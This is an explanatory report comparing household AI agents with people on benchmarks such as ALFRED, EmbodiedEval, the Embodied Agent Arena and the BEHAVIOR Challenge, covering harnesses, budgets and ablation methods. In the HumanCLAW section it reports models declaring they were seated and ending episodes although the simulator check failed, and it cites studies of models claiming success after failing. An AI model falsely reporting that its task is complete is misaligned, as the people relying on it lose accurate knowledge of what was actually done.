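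There is more reason to doubt EPO's weighted scores. Path-length weighting can shrink the partial credit from failed episodes but never increase it. Before weighting, EPO's partial credit is 5.2 points (a goal-condition score of 67.52% minus a success rate of 62.35%). After weighting, it is 12.2 points, based on the weighted goal-condition score of 64.15% that Zhao and colleagues report. Either one of the figures is wrong or the leaderboard's averaging gives some episodes more weight than others. ESCAPE's partial credit does shrink, from 7.8 points to 5.8. EPO's unweighted success rate doesn't have this problem, though it is seven points higher than the best score Zhao and colleagues report for the unseen validation rooms.

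When ESCAPE works from the goal sentence alone, its success rate falls to 56.04% and the gap widens to 35 points. People apparently had the step-by-step instructions, so 30.2 points is the fairer comparison. The 35-point gap is closer to household use, since few people would give step-by-step instructions for washing a mug.

The extra instructions help surprisingly little, adding 4.8 points for ESCAPE, 2.0 for FILM and 1.8 for DISCO. The parser that ESCAPE shares with FILM probably limits the benefit, because it reduces all the instructions to a task type and four details. A person told to walk to the coffee maker on the right knows where to go, but the parser's output has no place for "on the right", so the agent has to search for it.

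### Two higher figures from other tests

Online lists of benchmark scores include some higher than EPO's. Wizwand's *Interactive Planning on ALFRED unseen (val)* lists 67.8% for Qwen2-VL-72B, a general-purpose vision-language model from 2024. That score comes from the validation set, so it isn't directly comparable to the test scores.

*Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (Bang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 85.78%, which Wizwand lists in *Instruction Following on ALFRED (Specific Success Rates)*. The result comes from a much easier test than ALFRED's own, on which people score 91%, so the five-point difference does not measure the gap between agents and people on ALFRED.

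Bang and colleagues started with 134 tasks from ALFWorld, which has no stacking tasks, and added versions that people had worded freely, for a total of 429 tasks. They copied the human score from the original ALFRED paper, so nobody has measured how well people do on these 429 tasks.

The agent also had help that ALFRED's test forbids. It received the correct list of subgoals, so it didn't have to plan the task. Whenever a subgoal required moving through the room, a planning program with expert knowledge supplied the movements, and the agent reached the right place without searching. The agent still had to choose each object action, draw a box around the target, notice when an action had failed, and decide when a subgoal was complete.

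Bang and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, for that part of the job. The model learned to imitate demonstrations, name visible objects, predict whether an action would work and recognise when it had reached a goal. Further training on cases where its answers were inconsistent brought the average to 85.78%, and letting it try an alternative after a failed action raised that to 86.48%.

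With the same supplied subgoals and movements, a version of the model trained mainly to imitate demonstrations scored 74.59%. That is higher than any test score in the ALFRED table, which suggests how much this help raises scores. Even with the planning and walking done for it, the best-trained version without retries failed 14% of its tasks, including a quarter of those that involved cleaning an object. People in the original trial failed 9%, although they had to find their own way around the room.

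## How general-purpose models perform as household agents

A general-purpose vision-language model can read an order, look at a picture of a kitchen and reply with an action. The strongest such models of 2026 completed about 75% of a small sample of ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks, while the best specialist agents completed about 60% of ALFRED's test set. But the general-purpose models worked with different actions and tighter limits, and no human score exists for their sample. On a different test, which offers the best comparison with people, they still trail people by more than 40 points.

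### People and models under the same rules

*EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested people and 19 vision-language models on the same 328 tasks in simulated homes, shops, offices and gyms. In 123 tasks, the agent must handle objects or interact with a simulated person, such as by finding someone's red glasses and bringing them over. In another 58, it must reach a place or object, and in the remaining 147, it must look around to answer a question.

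At each step, the agent sees first-person images and picks from a list of options, much as in EB-ALFRED. It moves between fixed points in the room, so it doesn't have to steer around furniture. Some actions work only under certain conditions. For example, "wash" works only when the agent and the object are next to a sink. An episode succeeds as soon as every goal condition holds, so the agent never has to recognise that it has finished. It fails if the agent gives a wrong answer or hasn't succeeded after 24 steps.

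The human participants weren't experts and didn't know the tasks. They saw the same images and chose from the same actions as the models, and they succeeded on 319 of 328 tasks (97.26%). The Wilson interval is about 95% to 99%, so this human reference score is more precise than ALFRED's 91%. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 25.00%, 72 points lower than the human participants. An agent that chose actions at random scored 5.49%.

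GPT-4o did worst on interaction tasks, which required it to change something in the room. About 40% of its actions in these tasks were attempts to handle something, and fewer than 10% of those attempts worked. For people, such attempts made up 19% of actions, and 97% of them worked. People waited for the right conditions before picking up or using things, but the model often didn't.

The 24-step limit probably explains little of the gap. Expert demonstrations took 10.7 steps on average, and when Cheng and colleagues gradually raised the limit from one step to 25 on interaction tasks, each increase helped less than the last. They ran the models with no randomness in their output, which made repeated mistakes more likely. All the models did slightly better with some randomness, so GPT-4o's 25% may be a little low.

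### What the surrounding software adds

Twenty-two months later, *EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 54.57% on the same benchmark with Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model. The team built a more elaborate harness (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices) and did not train the model for these tasks.

EmbodiedBrain's harness builds a three-dimensional map from depth readings and camera positions, and shows the model a top-down view of it. The model can point to a spot on the map, and a route planner takes it there. The model can also mark locations, save images and keep a record of its progress. A separate vision program suggests objects that may matter for the task.

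| EmbodiedEval tasks | Number | People | GPT-4o | Qwen3.8-27B in EmbodiedBrain | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 147 | 96.6% | 34.7% | 61.9% | 34.7 |
| Navigation | 58 | 96.6% | 31.0% | 58.6% | 37.9 |
| Interaction | 123 | 98.4% | 10.6% | 43.9% | 54.5 |
| All | 328 | 97.3% | 25.0% | 54.6% | 42.7 |

The remaining gap is largest for interaction, the part of EmbodiedEval closest to housework. Unlike this model, people had no depth readings or overhead map, so the 43-point overall gap would probably be wider if the model had worked from the same images.

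Results on SpatialWorld, another benchmark that Du and colleagues used, show more clearly how much the harness contributed. Qwen3.8-27B completed 9.3% of the interaction tasks set in AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ALFRED, when it used SpatialWorld's own harness, and 86.1% when it used EmbodiedBrain. In ProcTHOR, which generates its houses automatically, the same change raised success from 2.4% to 64.6%.

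Much of the improvement came from letting the model choose a destination and using a planner to move the agent there. When the team kept the maps but had the model issue individual movement commands, success in ProcTHOR was only 22.8%.

A stronger model can also make up for a plain harness. With SpatialWorld's own harness, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 76.8% in AI2-THOR and 57.5% in ProcTHOR, while the older GPT-5 scored 16.1% and 0%. SpatialWorld's results therefore don't support a single figure for how well vision-language models perform in simulated homes.

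The choice of harness sometimes matters less. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which tested eight agents, switching a model to another harness changed its success rate by at most 12 points. Adding more parts doesn't always help either. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined different memory and reasoning methods on ALFRED and three other benchmarks, and found that a memory module helped only when it stored information in a form that suited the reasoning method.

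### Ten models in the Embodied Agent Arena

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent trial, which tested ten models on 1,000 cases called the Embodied Agent Arena. The researchers deliberately kept the harness plain, using the tools that came with each benchmark but adding no mapping or vision software of their own.

The arena's planning section has 157 tasks, and each model attempted each task once. Only some of them involve acting in a home from images:

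- ALFRED and ALFWorld supply 20 tasks each. The arena uses ALFWorld's visual mode.
- HumanCLAW supplies 13 tasks in which a simulated body must walk to something or sit on it.
- VirtualHome supplies 21 household tasks that the model solves by writing symbolic commands.
- ScienceWorld supplies 73 science experiments in text, such as measuring a melting point.
- DiscoveryWorld supplies ten investigations, such as working out which of three archaeological sites is the oldest.

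In the ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks, the model writes a short Python program that calls ready-made functions for looking, searching, walking, handling objects and remembering. The harness runs the program and returns any new images, and then the model writes the next program. Each episode is limited to eight rounds (one program per round), 320,000 tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes), 120 steps in the simulator, 540 function calls and 20 minutes. Episodes that end in a technical error count as failures.

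The table gives the number of tasks completed and the share of correct answers to the arena's 220 spatial questions about images and videos. The last three models have openly released weights.

| Model | Spatial questions | All planning (of 157) | ALFRED (of 20) | ALFWorld (of 20) | ALFRED and ALFWorld (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 126 (80.3%) | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 110 (70.1%) | 14 | 16 | 30 |
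| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 100 (63.7%) | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 76 (48.4%) | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% | 76 (48.4%) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.7% | 70 (44.6%) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 58 (36.9%) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 51.6% | 49 (31.2%) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 50.6% | 30 (19.1%) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.0% | 30 (19.1%) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

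The overall planning score is a poor guide to household skill because ScienceWorld and VirtualHome make up 60% of the tasks. Without them, Astra's success rate falls from 80.3% to 66.7% and Fable's from 63.7% to 33.3%.

On ALFRED and ALFWorld, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon completed more than twice as many tasks as any other model. The open-weight models completed four or five each. (The paper's text gives a range of four to eight, which doesn't match its table.) Three closed models completed only five to seven, so open and closed models are not clearly separated in the household results.

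Tasks with two objects were much harder than tasks with one. The two leading models succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts to place one object, but in 9 of 16 attempts to place two. The other eight models together succeeded in 14 of 64 attempts with one object and 4 of 64 with two.

### Why 75% can't be subtracted from 91%

Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 of the 40 ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks, or 75%, which is 16 points below ALFRED's human reference score. That gap is about half of what remains for ESCAPE, but the sample is far too small to support so exact a figure. The 95% Wilson interval for Gemini's score runs from about 60% to 86%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human score as well, by Newcombe's method, the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 32 points. Gemini's result is also the highest of ten, so luck may have raised it slightly.

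A larger sample wouldn't make the subtraction valid, because the two scores come from different tests:

- **Tasks.** Half of the 40 tasks come from ALFWorld, for which the 91% is not a human score. ALFWorld is also open to shortcuts. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found that a fixed search routine can solve its text mode.
- **Actions.** The models called ready-made functions for searching and walking, whereas people moved through the room step by step.
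- **Chances to look.** People could look at the screen after every action. The models received new images only between programs, so they had about eight opportunities to study the room and change their plans.

The ready-made functions make the test easier for the models, and the small number of rounds makes it harder. Nobody has measured either effect, so the gap on equal terms could be smaller or larger than 16 points.

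The 20 ALFRED tasks alone are too few to show whether general-purpose models have overtaken specialist agents. Astra completed 15 of them (75%), with an uncertainty interval of 53% to 89%. That range includes the scores of the specialist agents EPO (62.35%) and ESCAPE (60.79%), which, unlike Astra, had to guide their own movements and outline objects.

The differences within the arena are easier to interpret because all ten models attempted the same tasks with the same limits. Gemini 4 Argon and Astra have scores only one task apart, which is not a meaningful difference when each model attempted each task once. The gap between Astra and Fable is 16 tasks, which is too large to attribute to chance.

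### Good answers and unfinished tasks

Qwen 3.8 Max scored almost as well as Astra (68.9% against 69.4%) on the spatial questions, such as which object is nearer to the camera or how the camera moved between two pictures. But Qwen completed only 36.9% of the planning tasks, against Astra's 80.3%, and five of the 40 ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks, against Astra's 29. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored within about four points of Astra on the spatial questions, but Opus completed only 12 of the 40 tasks and Gemini six.

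Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the added demands of interactive tasks. A question comes with the relevant images, whereas an agent in a kitchen has to decide where to look, keep track of what its actions have changed and satisfy every goal condition at the end.

Qwen 3.8 Max completed 19 of the arena's 21 VirtualHome tasks, one fewer than Astra, so it can turn a simple household order into suitable commands. Most of those tasks are short, though, and a third only require switching something on. On the arena's ScienceWorld tasks, which involve longer procedures, Qwen completed 29 of 73 and Astra 64. ScienceWorld has no images, so poor visual perception can't explain that difference. A model that sees well enough to answer questions may still fail at long procedures.

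Some of the difference may come from programming errors, because a model has to write valid code before it can do anything in the arena. On CALVIN, a robot-arm benchmark, 103 of Qwen 3.8 Max's 200 rounds produced errors, and 95 of those were Python syntax errors. If it made similar mistakes in the household tasks, it would have lost several of its eight rounds before touching an object. The arena's planning score therefore measures both planning and the ability to use this interface.

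### Wrong destinations and false finishes

One ALFRED task in the arena requires a clean bar of soap in a bathtub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate object from the bathtub. DeepSeek's model washed the soap, put it in "Bathtub" and met one of the three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same at first, but then moved the soap to "BathtubBasin" and succeeded. Qwen 3.8 Max also corrected the destination, after inspecting the bathtub and washing the soap again.

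Most people would consider soap in the bath a finished job, so this failure depends partly on the simulator's vocabulary. It is still useful for comparing the models, because all three produced the right steps but only two identified why those steps hadn't worked.

Models made a more serious kind of error in HumanCLAW's sitting tasks. In one, which required finding a couch, approaching it and sitting down, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model both gave the command to sit, reported that they were seated and ended the episode, but neither passed the simulator's check. They had used 44 and 70 of their 101 rounds, respectively, so both had plenty left to try again.

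The ten models failed all 80 attempts at HumanCLAW's eight sitting tasks, but at different stages. Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 cm of the seat and gave the command to sit in seven of its eight episodes, and Astra did so in five, while Fable never found the target. In VirtualHome, where sitting down takes only a symbolic command, eight of the ten models completed all three sitting tasks. In HumanCLAW, the models struggle to get a simulated body onto the seat and to recognise when it isn't seated.

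The check may partly explain the failures, because when every attempt fails, the requirement may be stricter than a person would consider reasonable. A human trial of these eight tasks would show whether it is. Huang and colleagues also can't tell from the check which posture or contact condition the models failed to meet.

*From Language to Action* (2026) also found that language models sometimes reported success after failing, by comparing what they believed about their robot tasks with the state of the simulator. The VIGIL benchmark, used in *Capek 0.5* (2026), gives one score for reaching the required state and another that also requires a correct final report. Better agents may make fewer false reports, since in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), models that performed tasks better were generally also better at judging their own progress. EmbodiedEval's interaction tasks can't show whether an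 agent would declare success too early, because each episode ends automatically when the goal conditions hold.

Even with a good map, an agent can find the right object and still fail. Du and colleagues examined 40 failed interaction episodes and attributed 13 of them to the agent not completing the action after it had identified the right target.

### The tasks that no model completed

On 15 of the arena's 157 planning tasks, all ten models failed. Nine of these tasks come from HumanCLAW, which supplies only 8% of the planning tasks. They are the eight sitting tasks and one that involves walking to a television. The other six are two tasks from ALFRED, two from ALFWorld and two ScienceWorld experiments.

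At least one model completed each of the other 36 ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks, or 90% of the 40. That figure is close to the human score on ALFRED, but it counts a task as completed if any of the ten models succeeded, whereas the people in ALFRED's trial had one attempt per instruction. The models also differed in which tasks they completed, and 20 of the 40 tasks were each completed by only one or two models.

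The models succeeded on partly different tasks, though. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon between them completed 137 of the 157 planning tasks, 11 more than Astra alone, and the other eight models added only five more. A household agent could benefit from combining models only if it could tell during a task which one was going wrong.

### Limits of skill and limits of budget

All 11 of Astra's failures on ALFRED and ALFWorld came when it had used up its budget, so its total of 29 successes depends partly on the limits that Huang and colleagues chose. A few more rounds would probably have turned some failures into successes. Several successful episodes also came close to those limits. Sol needed six rounds and Fable seven to wash a bar of soap and put it on a counter, and in an additional run Opus 5.5 completed a task with a lamp in its eighth and last round.

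A model that runs out of rounds may not have needed more of them. Qwen 3.5 27B used all eight rounds on an ALFRED task with a remote control and a lamp, while the larger Qwen 3.5 397B completed the same task in five. In a ScienceWorld task that required moving an animal, DeepSeek's model used all eight rounds without discovering which object it needed. It spent three of them checking the situation and finished with 89 of its 100 simulator steps unused. Opus 5.5 worked out that a blue jay's egg counted as an animal and completed the task.

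HumanCLAW better shows how models perform with a large budget, since it allows 101 rounds, two million tokens and three hours. In one episode, Gemini 4 Argon searched for a plant for 73 rounds, turning 48 times and moving 24 times, and used 1.95 million tokens without finding it. A person who searched the home that thoroughly would probably have found the plant or concluded that it was somewhere else.

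Such searches use many tokens because the model processes earlier information again in each round. In seven HumanCLAW episodes that Huang and colleagues examined, this repeated input made up 98% to 99% of all tokens. A token limit therefore restricts long episodes more than it first appears to, and a harness that kept a short record of places already searched could avoid much of this token use.

Limits also differ widely between benchmarks. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) allows 100 decisions per task, EmbodiedEval allows 24 steps, and ALFRED's own rules allow 1,000. The units differ too. One round in the arena can contain many actions, so an agent limited to eight rounds there isn't necessarily worse off than one limited to 24 steps in EmbodiedEval.

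Researchers could separate the two causes in the arena by repeating its household tasks with eight, 16 and 32 rounds and raising the other limits in proportion, much as Cheng and colleagues varied the step limit in EmbodiedEval. If Astra's success rate kept rising, the limits would account for many of its 11 failures, but if it levelled off after 16 rounds, most of the remaining failures would reflect a lack of skill.

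## Household tasks that require control of a robot body

ALFRED's simulator picks up a mug for the agent on a single command. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the agent has to drive a robot to the counter, lean its torso forward, reach for the mug, close a gripper around it, and carry it away without dropping it or hitting a cupboard. If the mug falls, it stays on the floor until the robot picks it up.

The 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition on these tasks, fully completed 12.4% of the test episodes. The 2026 winner completed 48.2% of episodes on a larger set of tasks. Neither figure has a human reference score for comparison.

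### From one command to thousands

The challenge's default robot is the R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid with two arms that each end in a simple gripper. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a command to this robot as a list of 23 numbers. Three set the speed of the base, four move the torso, seven move each arm, and one opens or closes each gripper.

The robot carries out about 30 such commands per simulated second. The average demonstration in the 2025 challenge lasted 397 seconds, or roughly 11,900 commands, compared with 50 actions in ALFRED. Agents usually produce the commands in batches that each cover about a second. Batching reduces the number of decisions, but a robot that finishes each batch before looking again can't react to a slipping mug until the next batch.

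An agent in the BEHAVIOR Challenge receives more sensor data than one in ALFRED. It gets colour and depth images from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, as well as readings of the robot's joints. The challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 forbid any other simulator data during a test, including the positions of objects and of the robot itself.

Grasping takes up a large part of the work. In *Openpi Comet*, their report on the 2025 runner-up, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the demonstration video showed each skill. Moving around accounted for 33% and picking things up for 24%. In an average demonstration, the operator therefore spent more than a minute and a half picking things up, an action that ALFRED treats as a single command.

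### The Q-score

The challenge ranks entries by Q-score, which gives credit for unfinished tasks much as ALFRED's goal-condition score does. For one episode:

Q = goal conditions met at the end / all goal conditions

Some goals allow several arrangements of the objects. In those cases, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the software scores the robot on the arrangement it came closest to.

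One BEHAVIOR-1K activity is assembling gift baskets. Suppose a simplified version requires a candle and a cookie in each of two baskets, which makes four conditions. The robot fills the first basket, puts a candle in the second and drops the last cookie on the floor. Its Q-score is 3/4 = 0.75, and the episode still counts as a failure.

A team's Q-score is the average over all its episodes, so 0.6 doesn't mean that the robot completed 60% of its tasks. If it completes two episodes out of ten and meets half of the conditions in the other eight, its Q-score is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/10 = 0.6 and its success rate is 20%. With both numbers, one can work out how far the failed episodes got:

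average share of conditions met in failed episodes = (Q − S) / (1 − S)

Here S is the success rate. In the example, this gives (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

### The 2025 challenge

The first challenge had 50 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking hot dogs, in three simulated houses. Operators recorded the 10,000 demonstrations, 200 for each task, with JoyLo, a set of controls made from two game controllers and two toy robot arms. The hidden test used ten new starting arrangements of each task, or 500 episodes in all.

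Robot Learning Collective, a team of three independent researchers, won with 62 complete successes (12.4%) and a Q-score of 0.260. Comet, a team from NVIDIA Research, came second with 57 (11.4%) and a Q-score of 0.251. But Comet had the higher success rate on the public test arrangements, 14.4% against 11.2%, so the two teams performed about equally well.

Both teams adapted π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. The winners replaced the instruction with a learned code for each task, which they could do because the same 50 tasks appeared in training and in the test (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*). The best household robot of the 2025 challenge therefore didn't follow instructions in English, and its score measures how well it carried out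 tasks that it had seen 200 times.

Even so, its results varied widely by task. It had almost solved some, except from awkward starting positions, and failed all ten attempts at others. Comet's system succeeded at least once on 22 of the 50 tasks.

### Why the robots failed

The winners found that when the robot never completed a task, usually one step was too hard and the robot could do the rest. Typically that step required very precise handling, and human operators often failed at it too. In other cases the robot had to follow a sequence slightly more carefully than it could.

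A simpler problem was that the robot didn't retry failed grasps. It would close its gripper on nothing and carry on as if it were holding the object. The demonstrations left out missed grasps, so the network had no examples of reopening the gripper after one. Robot Learning Collective added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it had closed completely, since a fully closed gripper is normally empty, and the robot began to recover from its misses. Training on all 50 tasks also helped. The resulting network sometimes picked up an item it had dropped, using a skill from another task, whereas a network trained on a single task never recovered from a mistake.

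Some errors came from poor memory. A robot that has just lifted a radio sees almost the same image as one that is about to put it back. In the popcorn task, the network confused opening the microwave with pressing its button. Larchenko and colleagues divided each task into five to 15 stages and trained the network to estimate which stage it had reached. They filtered out stray errors by taking a vote over recent estimates, then fed the result back into the network as an extra input.

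Vision may have mattered too. On the radio task, Qu and colleagues raised success from 30% to 60% by giving the same kind of agent sharper images. Their reported rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per setting. The improvement would then be from six successes to 12, and could partly be luck. Still, a missed grasp doesn't necessarily mean poor arm control, because a robot that sees a blurred radio can also reach for the wrong spot.

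Comet's agent was also inconsistent. The team saved several versions of its network during training, and the final set of models reached a Q-score of 0.22 on the public arrangements. Choosing the best version for each arrangement after the fact would have raised the score to 0.31. The robot could therefore do more than it did reliably, although choosing the best of many attempts also raises the score through luck.

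The frequency of each cause is less certain, because Robot Learning Collective classified failures on only 15 of the 50 tasks and calls the labels subjective. Larchenko and colleagues also say they prioritized winning over careful experiments and can't tell which of their additions were necessary.

### Entrants with privileged information

The 2025 challenge had a second track, in which agents could use privileged information from the simulator during the test, such as the exact location of an object, so that they didn't have to search for it or recognise it. Even so, the best entry in this track, from the team Embodied Intelligence, completed 5.2% of the hidden test episodes and had a Q-score of 0.095, well below the leaders in the standard track.

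Knowing the exact positions of objects did not give agents a large advantage, as it should have if finding objects had been the main difficulty. This suggests that control was a limit. An agent with those positions still has to move 14 arm joints to close its gripper around a handle.

The comparison doesn't prove this, because different teams built the agents. Embodied Intelligence may have had less computing power, a weaker network or less time, and nobody ran the 2025 winner with and without the extra data. Below the top places, the same leaderboard supports the opposite conclusion. The three privileged entries ranked fifth, sixth and eighth of 18, while the median standard-track entry had a Q-score of 0.009 on the public arrangements. Strong teams may have preferred the standard track. Its rules also let them use extra simulator data in training, so they gave up less than it might seem.

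### The 2026 challenge

The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks, 20,000 demonstrations and seven houses, and it dropped the privileged track. It drew 57 entries, up from 18. The North Star, a team from Huawei's Noah's Ark laboratory, won the challenge, according to *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易). IF1001, the team of He and colleagues from the company Intellifusion, came second.

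| Hidden test | Full success | Q-score | Conditions met in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: Robot Learning Collective (1st) | 12.4% | 0.260 | 16% |
| 2025: Comet (2nd) | 11.4% | 0.251 | 16% |
| 2025: Embodied Intelligence (5th, privileged) | 5.2% | 0.095 | 5% |
| 2026: The North Star (1st) | 48.2% | 0.683 | 39% |
| 2026: IF1001 (2nd) | 41.2% | 0.615 | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the other two using the formula above. In 2025, an agent that failed an episode had usually done very little of what the task required, whereas in 2026 it had done more than a third.

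The fourfold rise in full success compares results from two different versions of the test. Half of the 2026 tasks were new, and these were probably shorter than the old ones. The average demonstration fell from 397 to 352 seconds, so if the organisers kept the old demonstrations for the old tasks, demonstrations of the new tasks average about 306 seconds. However, stricter time limits and a larger number of houses made the test harder.

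Easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. If the 2026 winner had done no better than its predecessor on the 50 old tasks, it would have needed to complete 84% of the new ones to average 48.2%. The North Star also entered in 2025 and came fourth with 7.6%.

One other result allows a comparison on unchanged tasks. He and colleagues report that G0.5, a model from the robot maker Galaxea, had a Q-score of 0.314 on the public 2025 arrangements, compared with 0.2605 for the 2025 winner. This improvement is much smaller than the one between the two challenges, but G0.5 is a different system from the 2026 leaders, so its score doesn't show how well they would do on the old tasks.

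### Programs, predictions and a general-purpose model

The two leading teams of 2026 took very different approaches. The North Star used a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software. The agent read the task description, studied the demonstrations and experimented in practice arrangements. It then wrote a program to control the robot, combining established robotics tools for mapping, route planning and correcting movements.

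After each run, the agent compared the program's log with the video. If the log recorded a successful grasp but the video showed the object still on the table, for example, the agent would change how the robot gripped or add a second attempt. People could also make corrections at this stage. The team kept the programs that worked and reused parts of them in other tasks. During the test, the system chose between these programs and a trained vision-language-action model, depending on the task. This method addresses the failure that hampered the 2025 winner, because a program can check whether the gripper is holding anything and try again.

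IF1001 trained a single large network on all the demonstrations. The network is a world action model, which predicts the robot's next movements and what its cameras will show as a result. He and colleagues gave it images from the previous two seconds and a separate estimate of how far the task had progressed, so that it could tell similar-looking moments apart. They also trained add-ons for picking, placing, opening and closing. Their experiments compare whole configurations, so it is unclear how much each part contributed.

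A general-purpose model came surprisingly close to both winners. He and colleagues describe a system from SenseNova in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot using notes prepared from the demonstrations. It completed 37% of the 100 tasks (Wilson interval 28% to 47%), with one attempt at each. The team ran the test itself on public arrangements, so the result can't be ranked against those of the two winners. Preparation and execution together took more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, while a human operator needed about six minutes for an average demonstration.

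### Demonstrations without a human success rate

The 20,000 demonstrations show that people can do all 100 tasks with this robot through the JoyLo controls, but the data set contains only successes, so it can't be used to calculate how often people succeed.

Subtracting 48.2% from 100% would give the gap only if human operators never failed, and Robot Learning Collective's remark about steps that human operators fail suggests that they sometimes do. If operators succeeded in 98% of attempts, the gap would be about 50 percentage points, and if they succeeded in 80%, it would be about 32. Both human rates are invented, and the published data give no reason to prefer either.

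The time limits make this even harder to guess. The 2026 limit is 1.5 times the average time, so an operator who took 1.6 times the average would finish the job but exceed the limit. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allow agents one second of real time for each step, and a simulated second has about 30 steps. For the longest task, an agent therefore gets almost 11 hours to compute about 22 minutes of simulated movement, whereas a person driving the robot has to decide as it moves.

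A human trial wouldn't be hard to design. Operators who hadn't seen the hidden arrangements could attempt each one once, under the same step limit as the agents, and the organisers could count every failure. Since people and agents would control the same robot, the trial would compare how well they use it, without giving people the advantage of their own hands.

### Language models at the controls of a humanoid

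Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test in which language models write code to control a different robot. This one is a simulated Unitree G1, which walks and has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and may keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

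GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The 61% overstates how well the best model does housework, because the ten tasks include playing a tune on a toy piano, making a chess move, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Five of the tasks are closer to those in BEHAVIOR-1K: putting a box on a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants.

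Artificial Analysis' results imply that Astra completed at most 42% of its 50 episodes of those five chores. Of its 61 successes, 30 came from the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, where it succeeded in every episode. Another ten came from a walking task that every model passed in every episode. That leaves 21 successes for the five chores and the chess task combined.

The two loading tasks were the hardest. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the machine. Both tasks are simple to plan, since the robot only has to move things from a table or chair into an appliance. When Huang and colleagues gave models ready-made functions for handling objects, the best two placed a single object correctly in 15 of 16 attempts. The models and rooms were different, but such a wide gap is probably due at least partly to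 the difficulty of using the robot's hands.

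## What happens when one part of the agent is replaced or removed

To find out which part of an agent limits its score, researchers change one part and keep the rest of the agent and the tasks the same. In oracle substitution, they replace a part with perfect information from the simulator, such as the true outline of every object, and measure how much the score rises. In ablation, they remove or weaken a part and measure how much the score falls. Comparing a robot that has to load a dishwasher with an agent that places a mug by calling a function can't isolate one part in this way, because the model, the rooms and the body all differ.

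### A worked example

Suppose a household agent has to understand an order, find the right object and handle it, and it succeeds at these stages in 80%, 85% and 90% of tasks respectively. If the stages fail independently and a task requires all three to succeed, the agent completes 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 61.2% of its tasks.

| Stage | Reliability | Success if this stage were perfect | Success if this stage worked only 40% of the time |
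|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 80% | 76.5% (+15.3) | 30.6% (−30.6) |
| Finding | 85% | 72.0% (+10.8) | 28.8% (−32.4) |
| Handling | 90% | 68.0% (+6.8) | 27.2% (−34.0) |

The three gains add up to 32.9 points. The other 5.9 points come from tasks in which at least two stages fail, so fixing only one stage is not enough.

The gain from perfecting a stage also depends on the order of repairs. If engineers perfect understanding first, success rises by 15.3 points, or 39% of the shortfall. If they perfect the other two stages first, success reaches 80%, and perfecting understanding adds the remaining 20 points, or 52% of the shortfall. Both figures are correct, so a claim that language accounts for 39% of the gap means little unless it states the order of repairs. Averaging over all six possible orders gives 17.6 points for understanding, but this requires eight runs, one for each combination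 of perfect and ordinary stages.

Weakening the stages reverses their ranking. Weakening handling lowers performance the most because handling was the most reliable stage. A large drop in an ablation therefore shows that an agent relies on a part, even though that part may be working well.

In real agents, failures can cluster in the same tasks. A cluttered kitchen, for example, can make an object hard both to find and to pick up, so perfecting one stage helps less than the table suggests. Perfect information can also make another stage unnecessary, since an agent that knows where everything is no longer has to search. When researchers remove a part, something else usually takes over its job, so how far performance falls depends on how good the replacement is.

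### Perfect vision in OPEx

In 2021, Min and colleagues ran FILM with ground-truth segmentation, depth and language. FILM completed only about a quarter of ALFRED's test tasks in unseen rooms, so those runs are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2024, *OPEx* tested something similar with a stronger agent. In this agent, GPT-4 turns the order into subgoals, and a second GPT-4 component chooses skills such as looking around or walking to an object. Two vision networks estimate distances and outline objects, and the agent uses both to draw its map. Replacing the two networks' output with true distances and outlines raised success in the unseen validation rooms from 35.91% to 59.43%. Using better networks instead raised it only to 40.80%, achieving about a fifth of that gain.

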